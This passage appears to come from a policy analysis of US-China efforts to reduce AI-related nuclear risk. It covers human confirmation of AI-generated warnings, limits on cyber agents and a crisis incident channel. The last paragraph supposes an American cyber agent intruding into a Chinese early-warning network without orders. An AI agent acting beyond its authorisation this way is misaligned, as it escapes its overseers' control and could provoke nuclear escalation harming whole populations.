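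The Lima pledge is easier to keep because leaders can honor it without waiting or talking. A promise about warning and intelligence would have to go further. For example, the two governments could agree that no AI-generated warning would reach a leader until a person had confirmed it from an independent source, or that neither would send cyber agents into the other's nuclear command networks. Either commitment would address a more likely danger than a machine launching missiles by itself, but would be harder to keep. Officers who believed an attack was 15 minutes away, for instance, would be tempted to skip the confirmation.

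New agreements may still be possible. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there might be more room for cooperation on the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons than on other AI or nuclear issues. Traditional arms control is weak, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 and China was never part of it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

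The incident channel agreed in September could be more useful in a war than another statement of principle. If an American cyber agent broke into a Chinese early-warning network, Washington could use the channel to say that it had not ordered the intrusion and was stopping it. This would work only if Beijing answered and believed the message. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test calls in peacetime would at least show whether the other side answers.
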